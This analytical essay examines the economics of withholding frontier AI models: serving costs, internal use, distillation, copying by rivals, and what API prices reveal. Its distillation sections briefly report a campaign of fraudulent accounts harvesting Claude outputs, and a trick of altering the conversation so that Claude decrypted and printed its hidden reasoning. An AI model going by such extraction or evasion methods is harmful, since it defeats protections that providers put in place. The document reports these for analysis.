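OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's largest and best model for chat. It was very expensive and, unlike OpenAI's o1, could not write out a chain of reasoning before answering. The table gives OpenAI's prices and test scores for GPT-4.5, the models sold alongside it, and GPT-4.1, which followed in April.

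| Model | Price per million input / output tokens | Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Following hard instructions (OpenAI's own test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | 33.2% | 46.0% | 29.2% |
| o1 | $15 / $60 | 41.0% | 75.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | $75 / $150 | 38.0% | 69.5% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | $2 / $8 | 54.6% | 66.3% | 49.1% |

GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output. Testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in only 57% of everyday queries and 63% of professional ones. The model was also slow. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) reports that it took 112 seconds to produce a simple drawing of a pelican on a bicycle and 154 seconds to summarize a long online discussion. The summary cost $2.11, while the same number of tokens would have cost about 8 cents at GPT-4o's prices.

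Altman had planned to give GPT-4.5 to subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan and the $200-a-month Pro plan at the same time. But he said that it was "a giant, expensive model" and that OpenAI had run out of GPUs, the chips that run its models (TechSpot, 2025). Pro subscribers and paying API developers therefore got it first. OpenAI expected to install tens of thousands more GPUs the following week and add Plus users then, with business and university customers due a week later. The dates depended on chip deliveries, although the rollout looked like any other staged deployment from the outside.

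When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it wrote that it was still deciding whether to keep the model in the API "as we balance supporting current capabilities with building future models". On 14 April, OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that it would turn off GPT-4.5 for developers on 14 July, saying that GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities "at much lower cost and latency". Techzine reported that, according to a spokesperson, OpenAI was also phasing out GPT-4.5 to give priority to developing future models.

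OpenAI gave no safety reason for the staggered launch, the doubts about the API or the removal. It tested GPT-4.5 under its safety framework before releasing it. Anyone willing to pay could use the model, including people who wanted to misuse it. GPT-4.5 is therefore a clear example of cost limiting a model's release, whereas GPT-2's release was limited by concerns about danger.

Cost does not explain every detail of the removal. In a 2025 thread about it on OpenAI's developer forum, several developers asked the company to raise the price instead. One suggested doubling it and keeping a couple of machines on standby. OpenAI's announcements did not explain why it chose removal.

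A rough calculation suggests that the developers had a point. Outside experts guessed that GPT-4.5 had 4 or 5 trillion parameters (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*). At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill seven or eight servers with eight H100s each. Running one copy at a reasonable speed, with memory left for conversations, might take 300 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $600 an hour, or about $5 million a year, which OpenAI could cover by selling 4 million output tokens an hour at the existing price. So OpenAI could probably have afforded a small service for the developers who valued the model most. It must have judged that the chips, or perhaps the engineers who looked after the model, would be more useful elsewhere.

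GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for longer. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee there, so each extra answer used chips without bringing in more money. In an August 2025 post that Willison (2025) quoted, Altman said that only Pro users would have it because "it costs a lot of GPUs". OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 26 June 2026, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

GPT-4.5 was also a disappointment, which limits what the case can prove. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had meant it to be GPT-5. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, pointed out that o1 was better on most problems. He concluded that training ever-larger models was no longer the best use of compute, as Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) reported. OpenAI gave up a model that cost far more than its alternatives and was only a little better at some things. A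 company whose expensive model was far ahead of everything else could charge much more for it and would have more reason to find the chips.

### What AI researchers expected companies to do

A company has more reason to devote scarce chips to a model that can speed up AI research than OpenAI had to devote them to GPT-4.5. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked what companies would do with such a model. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. The table shows the number of interviews in which each reason came up. One interview can count towards several reasons.

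| Reasons to keep the model inside | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | 12 | Financial pressure | 10 |
| Limited compute | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security, or fear that the capability will spread | 6 | The company's business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Valuable uses in other fields | 4 |
| | | Secrets will get out anyway | 3 |

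The two most common reasons for keeping a model inside the company are economic. The security category, which contains six interviews, covers both distrust of what other people might do with the model and worry that rivals would copy it, so those interviews are not all about danger.

One participant put numbers on the compute argument, saying that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries, or ten times its cost. Nesov's estimates for Claude Mythos 5 imply that customers pay almost nine times what their tokens cost to produce. Both ratios are very rough, and the first was only an illustration. But they are close enough that a modest change in prices, or in how useful the model is to researchers, could make either research or serving customers the more valuable use of a chip.

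Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve advanced coding and research systems "increasingly" for internal use. A figure in the paper on the same question covers only the 20 participants whose position was clear. Ten of them expected internal use, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company.

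The paper does not explain why the two counts differ. "Increasingly" is a weaker claim, so the 17 may include people with mixed answers, such as those who thought a company would sell a weaker version and keep the best one. But the ten who made the plain prediction and the six with mixed answers make only 16, so at least one more person must have come from another group. The counting methods may also have differed, since an AI model sorted the participants for the figure, while Field identified the interview themes by hand. Ten out of 20 is the safer number to cite for the plain prediction that companies will keep such models in-house.

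The participants were predicting companies' decisions, and few of them would make those decisions themselves. They were also not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most of those who accepted had published on AI that improves AI or knew someone in the field. The interviews are better evidence that researchers were familiar with economic reasons for secrecy than of how often companies act on those reasons.

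Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how they divide their computing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes comparing how much computing a company uses to run models for its own staff with how much it uses to run them for customers. A rising internal share could mean that AI is doing more of the research, whereas if both uses grow at the same rate, the company might only be getting bigger. Companies probably have most of these figures already, because they track computing closely to control costs. It is harder to decide which category each job belongs in.

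### Keeping the best model for the company's own products

A company could also keep its best model for its own products instead of selling access to it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this might be the best choice for a company with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic had at the time, if competitors can't match those products with older models. It argues that if one or two companies are far ahead, they should sell their models at a high markup. It also predicts that if several are level, competition will push down the price of tokens, and most of the profit will go to whoever builds the best products.

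A company could have reason to offer a model only through its own product even without a chip shortage. A popular product may need as many chips as an API, so the company would be protecting its advantage more than saving compute. The public would still get some benefit from the model, unlike when a company keeps it for internal research. But other software companies could not build on it, and outside researchers could test it only through whatever the product allowed.

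Big Technology considers the scenario unlikely. It would probably destroy the companies' API revenue just as they prepare to go public. Altman also rejected the idea in an interview, saying of advanced AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

### The pressure to release

The need for revenue also gives companies a reason to release models they might otherwise keep for research. One of Field and colleagues' participants, the founder of a start-up, thought that people overestimate how likely companies are to keep their best models secret. The founder said the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, which requires them to manage investors' expectations and show growing revenue. Another participant, a researcher at a leading company, saw "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because AI companies know far less about other fields than their customers do.

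Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a related argument about timing in a June 2026 essay that Willison (2026) quoted. Ball wrote that companies spend enormous sums on training a leading model and earn back a significant fraction in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay uses up part of that short period. The US government had just asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners. Ball had an interest in the question because he was joining OpenAI. He had announced the move on 18 June, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported, and was due to start on 6 July.

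The cost of training shouldn't affect the decision, because the company has spent that money whether or not it releases the model. A delay does lose future revenue, but a shortage of chips makes that loss smaller than Ball's argument suggests. Suppose a new model would earn $260 per chip-hour and the company's existing model earns $200 (both numbers are invented). While the new model waits, the chips keep serving the old one, so each chip-hour of delay costs $60. If the chips would otherwise be idle, the loss is the full $260. If the new model would earn only $125, like the large model in the earlier example, a delay costs nothing until more chips arrive.

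A delay can still do lasting damage if customers switch to a rival's newer model or investors take the delay as a sign that the company is falling behind. These pressures are strongest for a company's main product, the model that most customers would move to. They are weaker for a very large model that would serve a few customers at a high price, which is also the kind of model a chip shortage is most likely to keep off the market.

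Ball also argued that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. He wrote that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve the hundred or so companies that a government might approve. That is a reason to expect economic holds to end when new chips arrive, because the company needs revenue from customers to pay for them. The exception is a company that can make better use of the new chips in its own research.

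## Keeping the large model and selling a smaller one trained from it

A company that finds its largest model too expensive to sell can still profit from it through distillation, which means training a smaller or cheaper model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The company pays to generate those outputs once and can then sell access to the student for as long as customers want it.

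### How a large model teaches a small one

Before it writes a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the form of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. At each position in the training text, developers calculate a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

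```
loss  =  − Σ  P_teacher(v) × ln P_student(v)      (sum over every token v in the vocabulary)
```

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and the teacher gave them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A student that gave them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would have a loss of 0.97. If it copied the teacher exactly, the loss would fall to 0.90, the lowest possible value. Ordinary training text contains only the token that came next, so it can't show the student that another token was half as likely.

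This method needs the teacher's full probabilities, and in its basic form both models must use the same vocabulary. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies don't give API customers those probabilities. Only the teacher's owner can use the method, unless the owner publishes the weights. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing the probabilities takes 400 kilobytes for each token of text, so developers may store only the largest ones. A small student also can't match a much larger teacher on everything, however long it trains.

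A simpler method is to give the teacher many tasks and train the student to reproduce its written answers. This needs only text, so a competitor can do it through an API. For programming tasks, developers can run the code and discard answers that fail, a step called rejection sampling. Using a better model to judge the answers produces better training data, as Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws*, a SemiAnalysis report.

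The student's training data no longer includes the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives. If the owner hides the teacher's reasoning, the data doesn't include that either. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 gives an idea of how much of the teacher's ability a student can still acquire. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The student solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition, and R1 solved 79.8%. On graduate-level science questions, the student scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error instead, it solved only 47% of the competition problems.

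A stronger teacher model doesn't always help. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand discuss repeated attempts to improve a leading open dataset by replacing its old teacher with a better one. Those attempts have mostly failed, and nobody knows why.

The teacher can also score the student's work. The student makes many attempts at each task, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce attempts like those the teacher scored highly. The teacher has to run throughout training, fast enough not to delay it. Each score gives the student little information, and the student can't learn from a success it never produces.

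Grading costs the teacher's owner much less than it costs a competitor. Lambert recalls that one company's final training run had 20 to 40 million attempts. Suppose a grader reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500 for each of 30 million attempts. A competitor paying the list price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, would spend $3.75 million. Anthropic would spend about $425,000, based on Nesov's estimate of its own costs for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. Attempts at long tasks can be ten times longer, in which case a competitor would pay $30 million for input tokens alone.

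### When distillation pays for itself

The company recovers the one-time cost of the teacher's output through a saving on every token it later sells from the student instead of from the large model:

```
                         teacher tokens × cost per large-model token  +  extra training cost
break-even volume   =   ---------------------------------------------------------------------
                         cost per large-model token  −  cost per small-model token
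```

In late 2024 Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, its largest model, and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table below uses these prices in place of running costs. Prices are higher than costs, but if both prices exceed costs by the same proportion, the error cancels out. The table leaves out the cost of the extra training.

| Output tokens from the teacher | Cost at $75 per million | Output tokens the company must sell to break even |
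|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | $1.5 million | 25 billion |
| 80 billion | $6 million | 100 billion |
| 400 billion | $30 million | 500 billion |

The first row matches the size of a dataset that Lambert's team used for its model Olmo 3. The second is the amount of output needed to produce that dataset if the developers kept only one answer in four. The last is the top of Lambert's estimate of what two Chinese companies extracted from Claude. Each break-even volume is only a quarter larger than the amount of teacher output, because a small model that costs a fifth as much to run saves four-fifths of the large model's cost on every token.

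A large AI company can sell 500 billion output tokens quickly. OpenAI's API was processing about 20 trillion tokens a day at the end of March 2026, according to figures in Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), *Are Open Models Catching Up?* If 2% of those were output, the share Nesov assumes for Claude, OpenAI would sell 500 billion output tokens in 30 hours. A company with a hundredth of that volume would take about four months.

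Running the teacher probably costs less than its list price suggests. No customer is waiting for the training data, so the company can run the large model slowly, in big batches. A model that is too slow to sell on the available chips can still be a practical teacher.

The formula doesn't include the cost of training the large model, which the company has already paid. It also holds only if customers accept the smaller model as a substitute. Some won't, and the company could sell them the large model at a higher price, as Anthropic did when it sold Opus alongside Sonnet. Distillation therefore reduces demand for the large model, but a company that sells none of it must have another reason, such as a shortage of chips.

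### Claude 3.5 Opus

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that Claude 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. In October it released an improved Sonnet instead, and the promise disappeared from its website.

In December, Patel and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus, which performed well, and had used it to write training data and grade answers for the new Sonnet. Sonnet became much better while its serving cost barely changed. They thought selling Opus made no economic sense when the improved Sonnet was so much cheaper to serve.

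Bloomberg had reported a month earlier that 3.5 Opus beat the older Opus in tests, "but not by as much as it should", considering its size and how much it cost to build and run (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*). Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* argued that both accounts could be true. If Opus had been dramatically better than Sonnet, Anthropic would have released it at whatever price made it profitable. OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription, so companies evidently believed that some customers would pay a lot for a better model.

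Neither account mentions danger, and the two differ less than they seem to. Bloomberg's sources were judging the results against the cost, and a model that isn't good enough to sell at five times the price can still be good enough to teach a smaller one.

Anthropic has never confirmed either of them. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in November 2024 that the company still planned to release 3.5 Opus, but gave no date. In January 2025 he denied part of the SemiAnalysis story, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the training of 3.5 Sonnet had not involved a larger or more expensive model in any way, "contrary to some rumors".

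It isn't clear which Sonnet Amodei meant. He dated the training to 9 to 12 months earlier, or roughly January to April 2024, which fits the version that Anthropic released in June. Patel and colleagues were writing about the October version. Both statements can be true if Amodei's denial covers only the June version, but if it covers both versions, the SemiAnalysis account is wrong on its main point. Amodei was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to deny that a larger model had helped train Sonnet. He was arguing that DeepSeek's low training costs were less remarkable than they looked, and said that Sonnet had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. An expensive teacher model would have weakened that comparison.

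Lambert repeated the distillation claim as late as February 2026, writing that Sonnet had overtaken Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from internal versions of Opus, but he gave no source. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic trained a 3.5 Opus and decided it wasn't worth selling. It is unclear whether Anthropic also used that model to train Sonnet.

Patel and colleagues hinted that OpenAI, too, was using its next large model, Orion, to train smaller models instead of releasing it. Two months later, OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. A company can train smaller models from a large one while it decides whether to sell the large one, so evidence of such training doesn't show that the company plans never to release it.

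### Llama 4 Behemoth

In April 2025 Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models and announced a third, the teacher model Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active for each token. Maverick, the larger of the published models, had 400 billion parameters, with 17 billion active, so Behemoth needed about 17 times as much arithmetic per token.

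According to Meta's announcement, Maverick learned from both Behemoth's probabilities and the tokens that actually came next, in proportions that changed during training. Meta calculated most of those probabilities while training Behemoth, so they cost much less than the teacher's output in the break-even example, where the company runs a finished model just to produce training data.

Meta had intended to publish Behemoth too. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed it to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve it, and that staff doubted it was enough of an advance to justify a release. In July the *New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training the model but delayed it because of poor internal performance, and that the teams working on it had stopped running new tests.

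Serving cost explains this delay less well than it explains the absence of 3.5 Opus. Anyone who downloaded Behemoth would have paid to run it, as with GPT-2, and Meta could have kept using smaller models in its own apps. Poor performance is the better explanation. Maverick also did poorly, despite having a large teacher, and Cloutier and colleagues write that its release ended the momentum R1 had given open models.

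Two weeks after the *Times* report, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Reports of Behemoth's poor performance had already appeared by then, but someone who knew only that Zuckerberg had written this and that Behemoth had not been released might conclude that Meta had kept the model back out of caution.

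### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 says Google used distillation to train Flash and smaller models. To save space, Google stored only a short list of the teacher model's probabilities for each token. It considered the remaining expense worthwhile because distillation greatly improved the small models, which cost less to serve. Google was selling the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at the same time, so its use of distillation is not a sign that it was holding back its large model.

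Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading companies "routinely distill their own models" to make cheaper versions, but doesn't say which Claude models Anthropic made this way. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models and published their weights, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Microsoft trained three versions of MAI-Thinking-1 to specialize in particular subjects, then combined their skills through distillation, as Lambert describes. Distilling from specialists doesn't imply that Microsoft had a larger model in reserve.

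Lambert says that leading companies have internal-only models for producing training data, but he doesn't name any. The companies' own statements show that distillation is normal, but not how often the teacher is a finished model that customers can't buy.

### Holding a model back so that rivals can't copy it

When a company sells access to its best model, competitors can also train their own models on its outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

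A quick copy shortens the few months of high margins that Dean Ball described. On Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, open models took 8.5 months to match the first version of OpenAI's o1, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, the two models that began the current period of AI agents. Cloutier and colleagues name distillation as one reason that secrets spread, and warn that open models which stay close behind at a fraction of the price could ruin the leading companies' profit margins.

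Delaying a model's release doesn't give a company more time to sell it before rivals copy it. If rivals need five months after the release to make a copy, a company that waits three months to release still has only five months of sales before the copy appears. The company gains from waiting only if it uses the model in the meantime, for research or in a product that is harder to copy.

How much rivals gain from copying is also uncertain. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect, while the other two companies' exchanges could have meaningfully improved their models. He adds that reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a model's ability, depends on the student model's own attempts. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that a delayed or restricted release would set back only the companies that have come to rely on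 distillation, and only temporarily.

Still, the wish to prevent distillation could change how companies release their models. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that builders of open models constantly distil from the strongest closed models available through APIs. Keeping a new model off the API, or adding it months later, would stop them from distilling the newest model. In his article on the Chinese companies, Lambert wrote that if distillation really is an extreme risk, companies will restrict their models to their own products. But he doubted that any leading company would give up its API soon, because customers expect one.

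Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 supports that doubt. API customers could use the model without a quantity limit from the first day. Subscribers to Anthropic's apps got it for two weeks, then had to pay for their use until Anthropic had enough capacity. A company that mainly feared copying would more likely have limited the API instead of the apps.

### The Fable 5 distillation classifier

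Anthropic chose to restrict one use of Fable 5 instead of withholding the whole model. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests for signs of distillation, just as other classifiers screen requests about cybersecurity and biology. When the distillation classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic tells the user. If the classifiers work, a competitor can still copy Opus 4.8, but not Fable 5's additional abilities.

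Copying a model through its outputs is hard to detect because a single request for training data can look like ordinary work. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts, coordinated across many accounts and aimed at one narrow skill. A classifier can therefore miss a careful copier or flag a customer with a large, repetitive job.

Anthropic later added a technical barrier to copying. Its API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so the model can continue its work. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user who altered the earlier conversation could get Claude to decrypt and print that reasoning. The API now rejects such changes for every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and for new accounts on several other models. Some honest developers have to rewrite their software, while users of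 Anthropic's own apps don't have to do anything. This shows why a company worried about copying might prefer to offer a model only through its own products.

### Why the motive is both commercial and a matter of safety

In its Fable 5 announcement, Anthropic justified the distillation classifier entirely on safety grounds, saying that copying could spread nearly the same abilities to models that other companies might release without adequate safeguards. Its February post had also made the commercial case that competitors could acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both presented distillation to the US government as a national security threat.

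The safety argument has substance because Anthropic can block a dangerous request to Claude but can't control a copy whose weights anyone can download. For a model with strong hacking skills, that lack of control matters even if Anthropic loses no sales. The same measure prevents both misuse and lost sales, so the company doesn't have to decide which it cares about more, and outsiders can't tell its priority from the measure.

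The scope of the restrictions is better evidence of their purpose. AI companies' terms of service generally forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build competing models, as Lambert notes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. A rule designed only for safety would exempt competitors with excellent safeguards, but this one doesn't, and it predates the models that most worry the companies. Anthropic's barrier against extracting Claude's reasoning also applies to new accounts on Claude Haiku 5.5, one of its small, cheap models. Haiku may have some dangerous abilities, but Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to protect it either way.

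Lambert has accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its competitive position, but his sharpest criticism in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* was of a different safeguard. It secretly weakened Fable 5's help with AI research until Anthropic replaced it with a visible one. Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to act against distillation, but he wanted the company to explain why it couldn't prevent the copying by other means. He suspected that full protection would make its models less capable and so less valuable to customers.

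## What prices reveal about cost, and what they hide

AI companies publish their prices, but not how much of each price is the cost of serving the tokens and how much is margin. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for their strongest generally available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Even with identical prices, one of these models could cost twice as much to run as the other.

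### A price as an upper limit on cost

If a company sells a service at the same price for months, the service probably costs less than that to run. This is weak evidence, because the company may be subsidising the service to win customers, and investors may be willing to fund that for years. Even without a subsidy, the price sets an upper limit only on the cost of the whole mix of tokens that customers buy, since a company can lose money on one kind of token and make it back on another. API prices are better evidence than subscription prices, because heavy users on a flat monthly subscription may cost more than they pay.

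Even when a model isn't subsidized, it can cost far less to run than its price. By September 2026 OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small, cheap model, by 80% since launch (Roytburg, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, 2026). If the new price covered OpenAI's costs, Luna by then cost at most a fifth of its launch price to run. Some of the cut may have come from savings. Later that month OpenAI launched the next Luna and the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol at half their predecessors' prices or less, and attributed the lower prices to improvements in inference and caching (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). The prices don't show how much of each cut came from lower costs and how much from a lower margin.

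What customers pay is no easier to interpret. Ramp, a corporate-spending platform, found that American businesses were paying an average of 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March. The average fell partly because of price cuts and partly because customers switched to cheaper models. Anthropic's customers paid an average of 90 cents, and OpenAI's paid 48 cents. Ramp's chief economist told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power". The gap could also arise because Anthropic's models cost more to run, or because its customers choose larger ones.

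A chip shortage can keep prices high without raising the cost of generating a token, since a company already selling all it can produce has little to gain from cutting its price. A price quoted only to selected partners is even weaker evidence of cost, because the company isn't trying to win customers in an open market.

Companies also need to recover what they spent on training. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, compared 18 models and found that a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher price. But models that cost more to train are usually larger, so they also cost more to run, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. With so few models, the link is only borderline statistically significant.

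### Open models as a yardstick

Prices are a better guide to cost when several companies sell the same model, as happens with open models, whose weights any company can download and host. Customers can switch hosts easily, so a host that charges much more than its costs will lose business. The lowest price that hosts sustain for months should be close to the marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more token.

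Closed models don't have this kind of competition, even when several companies sell them. In November 2026, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft's Azure all charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Amazon and Azure charged 10% more to keep the work in a particular region.

Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech compared daily use of open and closed models from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch among models from many companies. The average price was 23 cents per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones, as Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* Closed models still accounted for almost 80% of the tokens and nearly 96% of the revenue. OpenRouter represents only about 1% of world spending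 on inference, and its users are probably more willing than most to try open models.

The eightfold gap is partly margin, but outsiders can't tell how much, because the closed models may also be larger. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) put DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, and believe that the leading closed models have considerably more of both. The design of Claude Mythos 5 is secret, but by Nesov's guesses it has about 6 times as many total parameters as V4-Pro and 27 times as many active ones. Input costs depend mainly on active parameters and output costs more on the total, so an outsider estimating Anthropic's costs from the hosting price of V4-Pro would have to multiply by these guessed ratios, roughly 27 for input and 6 for output.

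Hosts may also use different chips from those of the company with the closed model, run the model at a different speed, or have too few customers to fill their batches. Some may sell at a loss, as Chinese companies may be doing in their current price war. An open model's price is a good estimate of what that model costs to serve, but a poor estimate of the cost of serving a much larger model that needs racks few hosts own.

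Du draws a stronger conclusion from one such comparison. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek then offered its own reasoning model, R1, for 55 cents. Du argues that o1's high price must have reflected market power, since no company could profitably sell reasoning at 55 cents if reasoning were inherently expensive. If DeepSeek was covering its costs, R1 does show that a reasoning model can be cheap to run. But OpenAI never published o1's size, so R1's price doesn't establish that o1 was cheap to run too.

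### Cost per task

Customers want finished work, and models differ in how many tokens they need to finish it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, therefore calculates a cost per task. It runs each model on the same set of tests, called the Intelligence Index, and applies the company's list prices to every kind of token the model uses, as it explains in *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol*:

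```
cost per task  =    new input tokens                × input price
                  + tokens saved for reuse          × cache-write price
                  + saved tokens used again         × cache-read price
                  + reasoning and answer tokens     × output price
```

The firm then takes a weighted average over all the tests. The table below gives its results for models with similar scores, each run at its highest effort setting, where it reasons longest before answering.

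| Test date | Model | List price per million input / output tokens | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | 61 | $2.03 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | 60 | $2.75 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 53 | $3.26 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 53 | $7.63 |

Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5 per token but only 26% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), so it must have used about one and a half times as many tokens. A customer who looked only at list prices would expect to save about twice as much by switching from Fable 5 to Opus 5.

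The September pair shows the opposite problem. Fable 5.1 and Astra have the same list price and score, but Fable 5.1 costs more than twice as much per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the reason: Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000 output tokens per task and Astra 27,000. At $50 per million tokens, that output costs about $3.90 for Fable 5.1 and $1.35 for Astra. Most of the remaining difference must come from input and stored text, which build up when a model takes more steps.

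These figures depend heavily on the tasks. On AA-Briefcase, a test made up of long office projects, Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task and Fable 5 cost $22.30 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Artificial Analysis also changes its index as models improve. It measured Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task on 1 September and $7.63 on 9 September, after it had moved to a version with harder and longer tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's prices hadn't changed in between, so costs are comparable only within one version of the index.

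In November, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol's input and output prices are a fifth of Astra's and its price for stored text is a tenth, so the same tokens would have cost between 10% and 20% as much. Lower prices alone can therefore account for the saving. But OpenAI chose both models' prices, and the 15% compares what customers pay. OpenAI's own costs may have fallen by a larger or smaller proportion than customers' bills.

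Even the order of prices within one company's range can mislead. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, with Terra in the middle. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that at every effort setting, either Sol or Luna matched or beat Terra for the same money or less. OpenAI has argued that customers should choose a model by the cost of the whole task, because a strong model that gets the answer right the first time saves on retries and checking. The argument is sound, though OpenAI earns more when customers choose stronger models.

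The amount of text in a token can also change. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it changed how the model splits text into tokens, so the same text could produce up to 35% more of them. Kan and colleagues call this an implicit price rise of 35%, since the list price per token stayed the same. The change didn't necessarily raise Anthropic's margin, because the model also had to process the extra tokens.

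The economics of releasing a large model also depend on its cost per task. In the invented company described earlier, a token from the large model took eight times as much chip time as one from the small model. If the large model needs only a third as many tokens to finish a job, the job takes about 2.7 times as much chip time as it would on the small model. Kan and colleagues say Claude Mythos offsets much of its higher token price by solving the same problem with fewer tokens. An outsider who relies on token price alone to judge a model too expensive to release will overestimate how much computing its customers would use.

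### Paying for speed

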